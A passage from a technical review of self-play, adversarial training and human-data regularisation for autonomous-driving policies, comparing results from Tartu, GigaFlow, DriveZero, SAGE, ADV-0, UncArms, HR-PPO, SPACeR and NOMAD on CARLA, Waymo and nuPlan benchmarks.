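| Red-light violations: Transformer | 2.20 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Red-light violations: GigaFlow | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles about as often as GigaFlow did, so collisions can't explain a gap of more than 60 points. Much of the gap comes from traffic violations. The team reviewed 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and found that in about 84% of them, the policy had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which its training reward allowed but CARLA penalises. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole in the reward. The stop line covers only the lane entering the junction, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane.

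Stop signs caused a similar problem. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, so the policy had no reason to stop at an empty junction. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, there was nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the policy stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

Other failures involved the roads. The policies left the planned route in 45% of scenarios and got stuck in 17%, sometimes halfway through a tight turn that they had room to complete. The team suspects that such turns were too different from those in Tartu. GigaFlow had an advantage here because it had trained on CARLA's maps.

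Some failures did involve other drivers. The Transformer collided with vehicles 15 times. CARLA's cars hit it from behind three times and caused one head-on crash, and one route began with the vehicles already colliding. The other ten collisions were five side-swipes, three crashes while overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two crashes at four-way stops where the policy didn't yield. The policies also got stuck when they met an oncoming car while overtaking. Both vehicles braked, and neither made way.

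The Transformer's results in traffic were less favourable on Waymax, where it collided in 2.20% of scenarios, five times GigaFlow's rate. The team examined 56 failures on Waymax, including departures from the road. In 38% of these, the policy passed another vehicle too closely, hit one that braked, or moved into the path of one that then hit it. In 32%, it hit the edge of the road, and in 20%, another vehicle appeared in front of the ego vehicle or on top of it.

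A test on the Tartu map shows that self-play can produce driving policies that cooperate without following the rules. The team set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on the main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. No collisions occurred, but the vehicle with right of way yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed only one outcome. The vehicles had learned to settle each encounter between themselves, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

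The standoffs, lane invasions and collisions during training all fit the Tartu team's view that its policies rely too heavily on others to cooperate. Avoiding a crash often takes both drivers, and drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of the training collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. The team didn't test the policies against drivers who cooperate to different degrees, so the size of the effect is unknown.

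The gap with GigaFlow is also weak evidence against randomised rewards. The Tartu networks are about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's, and the Transformer trained on 57 years of driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500. GigaFlow also adds a speed-based penalty to the collision weight, while the Tartu reward multiplies the weight by a factor that grows with speed. So a Tartu driver with a weight of 0.05 loses only 0.1 in a crash at 10 m/s, less than the 0.25 it earns for a waypoint. The crash doesn't end its episode either, because crashes end episodes only for drivers with weights of 0.5 or more.

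### Self-play compared with a single learner

None of these results shows whether self-play is better than training one ego in ordinary simulated traffic. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, compares the two more directly. Its driving policy, DriveRL, learns by PPO in scenes from the nuPlan recordings. In the standard version, only the ego learns, while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements in half of the training worlds and follow IDM in the other half. In the self-play version, the policy also controls up to ten other vehicles in each scene.

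The team tested the single learner and the self-play versions on three sets of nuPlan scenarios, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The single learner averaged 93.01 points and the best self-play version 93.11. Each was ahead in three of the six tests, and the largest difference was 0.63 points. Three other self-play versions, which added disturbances or data augmentation to training, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4.

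Self-play therefore gave no consistent advantage, but the test traffic was of the same two kinds that the single learner had trained with, so the single learner faced no unfamiliar drivers. The self-play version also trained for twice as many updates with a quarter as many worlds. DriveRL's network doesn't take reward weights as an input, so the experiment didn't test GigaFlow's combination of self-play and varied preferences.

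The Xiaomi team attributes the result to the benchmark, because interacting more naturally with IDM cars doesn't improve the score. The team used self-play to train the version it runs on a small fleet of real cars, arguing that replayed and rule-based vehicles don't respond as real drivers do. The argument is reasonable, but the report doesn't include a road test comparing versions trained with and without self-play.

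The standard DriveRL policy also scored slightly higher than GigaFlow on the nuPlan test used for both, with 94.25 against 93.80. At least on this benchmark, an ego trained with IDM and replayed cars can match one trained with millions of varied drivers. However, the score leaves out important parts of driving. When the Xiaomi team penalised running red lights in a separate experiment, violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the policy's score dropped in all six tests because nuPlan doesn't count these violations.

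### Trucks, cyclists and pedestrians

GigaFlow varies the size of its agents but moves them all with the same simplified bicycle model, so a pedestrian is in effect a very small car and a large truck is a long one. Later systems vary road users in more than size.

In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained one policy, PHASE, to drive both cars and trucks with trailers at up to 40 m/s. Its inputs include the vehicle's type and dimensions, a target speed, and a limit on how strongly it can accelerate and brake. The reward weights are the same for every vehicle, so drivers differ in capability and target speed but not in the weight given to avoiding a crash.

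Qiu and colleagues trained PHASE on invented scenes on US highway maps, then tested it on 512 recorded situations from German highways. Its vehicles reached their goals without causing a collision 96.3% of the time. An earlier self-play method trained on the same scenes scored 26.6%, or 43.7% with PHASE's network. This is strong evidence that the policy can handle new roads and starting positions. However, the policy also controlled the surrounding vehicles, so the test didn't include unfamiliar drivers.

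PHASE also penalises only the driver at fault in a collision, which Qiu and colleagues found important for stable training. Their rule assigns fault to the vehicle behind, or to both if neither is clearly behind. This makes sense when a car runs into a queue. But if a car cuts in just ahead of a truck and the truck hits it, the truck is penalised. The policy could therefore learn to depend on following drivers to brake, the same kind of dependence that caused problems for the Tartu policies.

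In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) argue that GigaFlow's random weights alone don't expose the ego to construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator adds these hazards to real maps from several cities, along with rule-based traffic and agents with random rewards, sizes and ways of moving. Training also uses a population of policies, so that an agent doesn't meet only copies of itself. They describe the resulting policy as the first fully learned one to lead both Val14 and the harder interPlan benchmark.

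*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) went further by training cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own reward and way of moving. Pedestrians prefer pavements and crossings but sometimes jaywalk, cyclists keep towards the edge of the lane, and drivers' collision penalty doubles if they hit a pedestrian. As in GigaFlow, each agent sees only its own reward weights.

Chang and colleagues measured how closely the simulated road users matched those in Waymo recordings. SHRED scored 0.631 for realism and GigaFlow 0.619, although GigaFlow used a scripted controller for pedestrians in this test. SHRED's score fell to 0.604 when every type of road user had the same reward and motion model. That drop may exaggerate the value of designing these separately for each type, because the shared motion model was the one for pedestrians, which suits cars poorly.

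The test of SHRED as an ego is more informative. Chang and colleagues trained a second policy on the same maps, with the same vehicle model and reward, but with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On interPlan's 80 difficult scenarios, which include jaywalkers, this policy scored 54.19 and the full version 67.50. On a broader set of 335 scenarios, it scored 66.65 and the full version 70.14. Training with pedestrians and cyclists who react and learn seems to help most where the ego must deal with other road users, though 80 scenarios is a small sample.

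However, adding more kinds of road user doesn't make up for rules missing from the rewards. Chang and colleagues warn that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the rewards leave them out, as happened at the stop lines in Tartu.

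## Training against drivers that seek out the ego's weaknesses

Random reward weights give the ego varied drivers to practise with, but don't steer those drivers towards situations the ego handles badly. As the ego improves, it learns from fewer of its encounters. Adversarial training rewards some of the social vehicles for making the ego fail, so that they look for its weaknesses.

### The max–min objective

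Lee and colleagues train the ego for the best average return over many drivers. Adversarial training aims for the best return against the worst driver:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi \in \Psi}\ J(\pi_\theta, \psi)$$

Here $J$ is the ego's expected discounted return when it follows the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the adversary $\psi$ controls some of the traffic. The inner minimum picks the adversary that leaves this ego with the lowest return, and the outer maximum picks the ego policy whose lowest return is highest. The result does not depend on how common each kind of driver is, so in the earlier example the cautious policy beats the bold one however rare hostile drivers are. Importance sampling, by contrast, tries to preserve those frequencies.

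The answer depends heavily on Ψ, the set of adversaries the designer allows. Suppose a third policy never leaves the side road and always earns 0. The cautious policy still beats it, because it earned 1.0 against the hostile driver. But if Ψ includes a driver who can hit the ego every time it pulls out, the other two policies earn −2 and the third becomes the best choice. Mei and colleagues warn that unrestricted max–min training can have this effect, leaving the policy without a useful learning signal so that it falls back on excessive caution.

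### A three-step recipe

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate a basic version on a simulated highway:

1. Train an ego with PPO among IDM cars.
2. Train an adversary against that ego, using TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience.
3. Train a new ego with PPO among the adversaries from step 2.

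Lee and colleagues also trained their social drivers against a first ego from IDM traffic. The main difference is that the highway adversary gets a reward of 1 if only the ego crashes, 0.5 if the two crash together, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. For crashes, this is close to the preference reward with β = −1.5, which would give 1.5, 0.5 and −1 if each vehicle's crash penalty is −1. But the adversary gets nothing for making progress, so its reward gives it no incentive to drive normally when it can't cause a crash.

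This reward also encourages ramming. An adversary that is certain to hit the ego earns 0.5 for doing so, while forcing the ego into a third car earns 1. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the subtler attack is better only if it succeeds more than half the time.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran 100 simulations with the adversaries and found that the new ego earned more reward and lasted longer than the first. This is unsurprising, since only the new ego had trained with those adversaries. The researchers did not test it against any others.

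### Overfitting to the attacker

Suppose the first ego brakes too late when a car cuts in from the left. The adversary learns to cut in from the left, and the new ego learns to brake early for cars on that side. If the new ego also reacts badly when the car ahead stops suddenly, step 3 won't reveal this weakness, because the adversary hasn't practised that attack. The new ego is then overfitted to one attacker instead of to IDM cars.

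Attacks depend on their target. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) used one method to attack several egos. A rule-based ego that kept rigidly to its lane was most vulnerable to side impacts (42.86%), which suggests that the attacker exploited this rigidity by cutting in. An ego driven by IDM failed in more varied ways, such as when another car braked suddenly or merged.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) points out that most adversaries aim only for collisions, while the ego's reward also covers progress and comfort. These adversaries won't look for situations where the ego gets stuck or leaves the road.

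An adversary rewarded only for collisions also has little incentive to move like a real car. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which a vehicle spins on the spot or makes a physically impossible turn to reach the ego. Training against these attacks could teach the ego to avoid dangers that don't exist in real traffic.

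Adversaries can stay within physical limits even against an unfamiliar ego. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that at most 0.04% of attacks were infeasible against two planners the adversary had not trained with. The share was zero on highway recordings and 2.32% at roundabouts. However, a physically possible attack can still be one no driver would make.

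### SAGE and attacks from other generators

Nie and colleagues try to keep attacks plausible with a method called SAGE. It starts from a network that predicts possible trajectories for a vehicle in a Waymo scene. They fine-tune two copies of this network on pairs of trajectories in which the better one is marked. For one copy, the ranking gives 90% of the weight to threatening the ego and 10% to realism, and for the other the weights are reversed. For both, any trajectory that breaks the map's rules, for instance by crossing a solid line, ranks below every trajectory that obeys them.

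Averaging the parameters of the two networks in different proportions produces attackers of intermediate aggressiveness without further training. During the ego's training, the mix shifts gradually towards the aggressive copy, and the share of episodes that include an attack rises from 10% to 90%.

SAGE plans the attacking car's path before each episode, based on the path the ego took in an earlier run, and the car follows that plan whatever the ego does. At full aggressiveness, SAGE hit an ego that replayed a recorded path in 76% of scenarios, but a trained ego that could react in only 28%. For CAT, an earlier method that picks the trajectory most likely to cause a collision, the figures were 95% and 30%. An ego can therefore escape many of these attacks by deviating from its expected path, which wouldn't work against a driver who keeps adjusting.

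Nie and colleagues trained four egos and tested each against three kinds of attack. The rule-based attacks bend a car's path towards the ego's future path. The table gives collision rates:

| Ego trained with | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Replayed traffic only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

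Each of the three adversarially trained egos has the lowest collision rate of any ego against the attacker it trained with, as we would expect if they had overfit. The CAT ego's rate rises the most against the other two attackers, by 7 to 9 points, while the SAGE ego's rate hardly changes. Still, all three kinds of adversarial training lowered the collision rate against every attacker.

The ego trained with rule-based attacks had low collision rates, but it completed only 50 to 57% of its route on average, compared with 66 to 69% for the SAGE ego, and it drove a third more slowly in the SAGE scenarios. The small differences in the table are uncertain, because the evaluation used 70 scenarios and the standard deviations are mostly 2 to 5 points. The SAGE and CAT egos are effectively tied on CAT attacks.

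### ADV-0 and an attacker that keeps learning

ADV-0, a method from the same three universities as SAGE, updates the attacker throughout training. It also changes the attacker's goal to minimising the ego's whole return, so attacks that make the ego stall or brake uncomfortably count too.

For each scene, a network proposes several trajectories $Y_k$ for the attacking car. ADV-0 chooses among them with probability

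$$P(Y_k) = \frac{e^{-\hat J(Y_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J(Y_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\hat J(Y_k)$ is the estimated return that the trajectory leaves the ego. The temperature τ sets how strongly the choice favours the worst case. Take three trajectories that leave the ego 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. At τ = 0.1, which worked best, their probabilities are 4%, 11% and 84%. At τ = 5, each has a probability of about a third, so the attacker is hardly more dangerous than random traffic. Temperatures close to zero also worked less well, probably because the attacker overwhelmed the ego early in training.

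Simulating the ego's response to every candidate would take too long. ADV-0 instead estimates the ego's reward by comparing each candidate with the ego's recent paths through the same scene. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with full simulations. The attacker then learns from pairs of candidates to favour the one that leaves the ego with less reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original traffic model. After each attacker update, the ego trains against the updated attacker.

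The tests cover six reinforcement learning algorithms with five training runs each. These are the average crash rates:

| Ego trained with | Replay | Rule-based attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | ADV-0 attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% | 24.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
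| Replayed traffic only | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% |

The ADV-0 ego has the lowest rate in every column, including those for attackers that only other egos trained with. The bottom row separates overfitting from the difficulty of the attacks. Compared with the replay-trained ego, the ADV-0 ego crashes 23% less often against its own attacker and 22 to 30% less often against the three unfamiliar ones. If it had overfitted to its own attacker, the improvement should have been clearly larger there.

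A version whose attacker chose trajectories by the ego's return but did not learn averaged 25.8%. Continued learning therefore accounts for only 1.8 points of the 8-point gap between the ADV-0 ego and the replay-trained one. The rest comes from training with attacks and from targeting the ego's whole return.

The unfamiliar attackers are still closely related to the familiar ones. SAGE and CAT both use the same trajectory-prediction network, and all of these methods alter traffic in Waymo scenes. A separate test used dangerous situations recorded in the Waymo data, such as scenes where cars came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. With reactive traffic, the ADV-0 ego had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for the CAT ego and 90% for the replay-trained ego. This is better evidence that the training carries over to events no attacker designed, though near misses remained very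 common.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proves a lower limit on the ego's return in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}]}$$

$J_{\text{adv}}$ is the return against the attacker, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the attacker and the original traffic model. The proof assumes that real traffic stays within a set distance of that model. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 140 times $V_{\max}$, so the formula guarantees a positive return only if the average divergence is below about 0.00005. An attacker that close to the model would barely differ from ordinary traffic, so the case for ADV-0 rests on its experiments.

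### Attacking what the ego observes

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, study an unprotected left turn in which an adversary distorts the ego's observations and all the surrounding cars follow IDM. Their method, CARRL, is relevant here because it trains the ego and the attacker in alternation, but it addresses vulnerability to distorted observations rather than to unfamiliar driving.

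The ego observes 26 numbers, including the distance, speed and direction of up to six nearby vehicles. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the adversary can interfere in at most five of them. The adversary chooses when to interfere and what acceleration to try to induce, such as hard acceleration just as another car approaches. A search then finds small changes to the 26 numbers that push the ego's policy towards that action.

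The adversary earns reward only for causing a crash, while the ego's reward combines speed and safety, so the game is not zero-sum. The ego stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from the attacked ones, because attacks are rare. Training also penalizes the ego if a distorted observation changes its choice of action too much.

The table gives success rates. DARRL is an earlier method that trains with distortions at every step:

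| Largest change to an observation | PPO | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.7% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 17.8% | 48.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.05 | 12.7% | 42.2% | 95.6% |
| 0.07 | 10.0% | 34.8% | 61.3% |

The CARRL ego drove about 15% more slowly than the PPO ego when there was no attack. It performed fairly well against an attacker that could interfere at every step, although it had not been trained against one. Its success rate was 6.5% lower than that of a version trained for that attacker, but it had 26.83% fewer collisions.

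These results show that the ego can tolerate some errors in what it observes, but not that it can handle unfamiliar drivers. Even if it observes a car's position and speed perfectly, it can still mispredict how the driver will react. CARRL's IDM traffic doesn't expose the ego to drivers who react in ways it doesn't predict.

### Rewarding drivers for causing uncertainty

A separate attacker requires extra training and may drive unrealistically. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the search for weaknesses into self-play. In its method, UncArms, one network controls all the vehicles, but half of them earn extra reward for making their neighbours less certain about what to do.

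At the start of each episode, every vehicle is randomly assigned a role, either *neutral* or *probing*. The network receives the role as a number, 0 for neutral and up to 0.5 for probing, and can drive differently in each role. Vehicles in both roles earn the normal reward for driving.

At every step, the method measures how uncertain the network is about each vehicle's situation. It runs the network five times, switching off different units at random each time. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the five predicted returns plus a measure of how much the five sets of action probabilities differ. If the network has learned a situation well, the five runs should give similar outputs.

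A probing vehicle's extra reward is the average change in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours:

$$R_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j}\left(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\right)$$

For example, the five runs might predict returns of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for a neighbour, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The probing vehicle then edges towards the neighbour's lane, and the predictions become 1.4, 0.2, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.48. If nothing else changes, the probing vehicle earns (0.48 − 0.06) ÷ 3 = 0.14.

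Marvi and colleagues reward probing vehicles based on the change in their neighbours' uncertainty, so that a vehicle can't earn reward merely by staying near a car that is already uncertain. When a neighbour's uncertainty drops again, the probing vehicle loses about as much reward as it gained, unless that neighbour is no longer among its nearest three. It can therefore earn more by raising a car's uncertainty and driving away than by staying to block it.

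Training lasts 1.5 billion steps. For the first half, all vehicles learn only to drive. The probing reward then increases gradually until step 1 billion and stays at full strength to the end. Leaving out the driving-only phase lowered the final score from 99.41% to 98.84%. In tests, every vehicle the network controls is neutral, and the uncertainty calculation is no longer needed.

As neutral vehicles learn to handle one kind of disturbance, that disturbance causes less uncertainty, so the probing vehicles have to find another. Unlike the highway adversary, they get no direct reward for a crash. But the method can miss situations in which the network is confidently wrong. For example, if every slow driver in training yields, all five runs may indicate that it is safe to go.

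### What the UncArms scores measure

Marvi and colleagues compare UncArms with plain self-play and with a small imitation of GigaFlow. On Waymo, each policy controls all the vehicles. On nuPlan and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, it controls only the ego while the others replay their recorded movements, and it gets no additional training. The score is the share of vehicles that reach their goal without a collision:

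| | Plain self-play | UncArms | GigaFlow-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: score | 99.29% | 99.41% | 94.70% |
| Waymo: collisions | 1.92% | 2.25% | 4.60% |
| nuPlan: score | 97.97% | 99.12% | 91.82% |
| nuPlan: collisions | 9.61% | 9.53% | 10.95% |
| Argoverse 2: score | 78.03% | 82.39% | 69.44% |
| Argoverse 2: collisions | 9.66% | 9.84% | 11.21% |

On Waymo, UncArms scores slightly better than plain self-play but has 17% more collisions and leaves the road more often (1.13% against 0.87%). Marvi and colleagues call the score improvement statistically significant, but with four training runs per method, the published averages and standard deviations give a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 for the score and 0.04 for collisions. The evidence that UncArms collides more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it scores better.

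The scores and collision rates also can't describe the same vehicles over the same period. A vehicle that collides shouldn't count towards the score, yet for UncArms the two figures add up to 101.66% on Waymo and 108.65% on nuPlan. The training simulator, PufferDrive, may explain this. Its developer, Emerge Lab, documents a mode in which a vehicle reappears after reaching its goal and later collisions don't affect the score. The lab also says that the collision rate counts every vehicle that collides at least once in the episode. Marvi and colleagues don't say which mode they used.

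This matters because they attribute the extra collisions on Waymo to vehicles that tried to reach their goal and failed. Only 0.28% of UncArms vehicles failed to reach their goal, while 2.25% collided, so most of the vehicles that collided must have reached it. If those vehicles then reappeared, the score would have ignored what happened next.

The transfer results are better evidence that the ego can handle unfamiliar roads than that it can handle unfamiliar drivers. UncArms hardly changed the collision rate on either dataset. Its scores are higher mainly because the ego reached the goal more often, in 93.05% of Argoverse 2 scenarios instead of 89.33% and in 99.24% of nuPlan scenarios instead of 98.27%. The other cars replay recorded driving and can't yield, hesitate or respond to a bluff, so these tests provide little evidence of whether practice with probing vehicles made the ego better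 at negotiating.

### The "diversity tax"

Marvi and colleagues argue that training one network to drive in many styles usually makes it worse at driving normally. They call this the "diversity tax". Their main example is the GigaFlow-style policy, which scored 94.70% on Waymo, compared with 99.29% for plain self-play. Policies trained with two other ways of encouraging varied behaviour scored about 98.3%.

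Every method trained for 1.5 billion steps, or about nine hours on one modest graphics processor, so the comparison is fair for short training runs. The original GigaFlow trained for a trillion steps, more than 600 times as many. A network that must learn many driving styles gets less practice with each, so it could lag early in training and catch up later. The version of GigaFlow tested here also varies only three reward weights, for goals, collisions and leaving the road, while the original varies ten.

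The choice of weights in the test could also matter. Marvi and colleagues tested all the adjustable policies at a "neutral" setting, which for UncArms means a role of 0, but they don't define "neutral" for a policy whose inputs are three reward weights. If the collision weight was low, the policy would have driven recklessly for that reason, however skilled it was.

The Tartu policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also had far less training than GigaFlow and performed worse. But neither project trained the same policy with and without random weights at several training budgets, which would show whether the drop in performance from random weights shrinks with more training. UncArms leads plain self-play on Waymo by only 0.12 percentage points, so longer training could also reverse their order.

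## Keeping simulated drivers close to human behaviour

Random rewards and adversaries make simulated drivers different from one another, but not necessarily more like people. If the simulated drivers all learned to drive among copies of themselves, they may share a convention that human drivers don't follow, and an ego policy trained with them will drive as if everyone follows it.

### Conventions that only copies share

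In the right-of-way test in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, copies of the Transformer policy avoided every collision, but the main-road car gave way more than half the time. To see why self-play allows this, suppose each driver gets a reward of 1.0 for going first, 0.8 for yielding, 0.5 if both wait and −1 if they crash. The pair's total is 1.8 whichever car goes first, and neither driver can do better by changing only its own choice, so self-play can settle on either order.

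A human on the main road has learned only one of these conventions. When the policy drives among copies of itself, it often pulls out of the side road. If it does this while the human keeps going, each is relying on the other to brake.

The policy also yields to pedestrians in its own way, usually by driving behind them instead of stopping. In 64 scenes where someone was already walking across a crosswalk, it stopped to let them pass in 14%, drove through behind them in 71%, and crossed in front of them in 15%. Passing behind works if the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed, as the simulated ones do, but not if a real one hesitates or turns back.

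Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) give two more examples in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Self-play has no built-in preference for the left or right side of the road, and copies of the same policy may drive closer together than human reaction times would allow.

### A penalty for departing from human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's remedy, human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), has two stages. First, a network learns to predict what human drivers did in recorded situations, a method known as behavioural cloning. The cloned driver then stays fixed as an *anchor*, while a new policy trains by self-play with a penalty for choosing differently:

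$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi$ is the policy and $\lambda$ is 0.06. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of penalty to keep their meta-policy close to the guiding policies. The weight can be small because the competing conventions often earn about the same reward, so a slight penalty can determine which one the policy learns. If people on main roads usually keep going, the anchor gives that action a high probability, which is enough to favour the human convention over its opposite.

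The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also affects which behaviour it discourages. Suppose that the anchor yields 10% of the time in some situation and the policy only 0.1%. The divergence is 0.37 in the order HR-PPO uses and 0.10 in the reverse order. If the policy yields 10% of the time and the anchor 0.1%, the two values swap. HR-PPO's order therefore mainly discourages a policy from dropping things people sometimes do, while the reverse order mainly discourages it from doing things people rarely do.

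### From 30 minutes of driving to 52 days

Two later methods changed the anchor and the amount of training. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the reverse order and a much stronger anchor, a traffic model called CAT-K that takes the whole scene as input and predicts a separate set of probabilities for every vehicle. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* returns to a simple cloned driver as its anchor, with λ = 0.075 and far more self-play, an approach it calls "spiced self-play".

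| | HR-PPO | SPACeR | Spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | cloned driver | traffic model | cloned driver |
| Human driving behind the anchor | 30 minutes | about 52 days | 10 minutes to 30 hours |
| Self-play steps | 140 million | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| Training scenes | 200 | 10,000 | up to 50,000 |

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested HR-PPO on 10,000 unfamiliar Waymo scenes. In one test the policy drove every car, and in the other it drove a single car among replayed human drivers:

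| | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed traffic | Goal reached in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned driver | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play with PPO | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| HR-PPO trained among replayed cars | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

The anchor nearly halved the self-play policy's collisions with human traffic. The anchored policy collided about as often as the cloned driver it imitated, but it left the road about half as often (9% against 19%) and reached its goal far more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky argue that self-play beats training among replayed cars even when the test uses replayed cars. This is true of the goal rate, but the policy trained among replayed cars (bottom row) had fewer collisions.

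Spiced self-play starts from a much better driver, because even its version without an anchor had 20 billion steps of practice. These are the results with replayed human traffic:

| Human driving behind the anchor | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
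| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly reduced them further. But the success rate barely changed, partly because the anchored policies left the road more often. HR-PPO policies also left the road more often, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute to imitating some of the cloned driver's mistakes.

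The anchored policy also took longer to complete an episode, averaging 6.4 seconds against 3.8 for the free policy, which rushed because discounting makes early rewards worth more. The anchored policy's crashes appear to have been milder too, with 2.0% involving an impact above 15 mph, compared with 23.3% for the free policy. But the severity figures published for the free policy imply an average impact of at least 2.5 m/s, while the published average is 2.1 m/s, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

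On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions with replayed humans from 4.9% to 2.6%. With IDM cars, which react to the ego, the rate fell less, from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the three-hour anchor lowered it only to 3.6%. The variety of training scenes had a much larger effect. Without any human data, increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions with replayed humans from 46.2% to 4.9%.

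### What the realism score measures

Both later projects measure realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Its score measures how closely simulated movements match recorded ones in speed and acceleration, interaction with other road users, and position on the road. The 30-minute anchor raised this score from 0.680 to 0.725. SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for the same team's version of HR-PPO. The two projects used different simulators and training rewards, so the absolute scores don't show which method is more realistic.

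Most of SPACeR's gain came from more human-like speed and acceleration, where its score rose from 0.327 to 0.411. Its interaction score rose only from 0.751 to 0.779. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a self-play policy with no anchor. The policy's overall realism score was 0.86 to 0.89, with nearly perfect scores for interaction and staying on the road but only about 0.5 for speed and acceleration. A higher realism score is therefore weak evidence that a driver gives way as people do.

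The score can also penalise sensible driving. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated one continued straight. The simulated car stayed on the road but received a low map score because it hadn't copied the turn. CAT-K and a similar imitation model scored highest on realism in the two projects (0.766 and 0.755), but both teams found that such models crash or leave the road more often than anchored self-play policies.

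The anchor may not need to be large. Chang and colleagues replaced theirs with a model a tenth the size that scored only 0.636 on its own, and SPACeR still scored 0.732. Self-play corrected many of the anchor's mistakes, as it had with the cloned drivers.

### Moving from Boston to Singapore

An anchor policy trained on drivers in one city may be wrong for another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tests this with a method called NOMAD. A policy first imitates drivers in Boston, then practises by self-play on a map of Singapore, with a penalty (λ = 0.08) for departing from the Boston policy. The self-play stage uses Singapore's speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of people driving there.

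Self-play on Singapore's map raised the share of Singapore scenes in which the Boston policy reached its goal from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on when training stopped. Realism rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. A policy cloned from 3,200 Singapore recordings reached its goal in only 55% of scenes. The improvement depended largely on the local map, since the same amount of self-play on Boston's streets helped much less.

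Cars drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. The map records the direction of each lane, and the simulated cars start in the correct lanes and head for goals further along them. A policy transferred from Boston to Singapore therefore meets oncoming traffic in simulation if it keeps to the right, and the collision penalty trains it to change sides. A policy transferred from Singapore to Boston without this practice drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on.

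Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. The share of cars that left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while the share that collided fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the main tests, the policy controlled every moving vehicle, so it didn't have to respond to local drivers.

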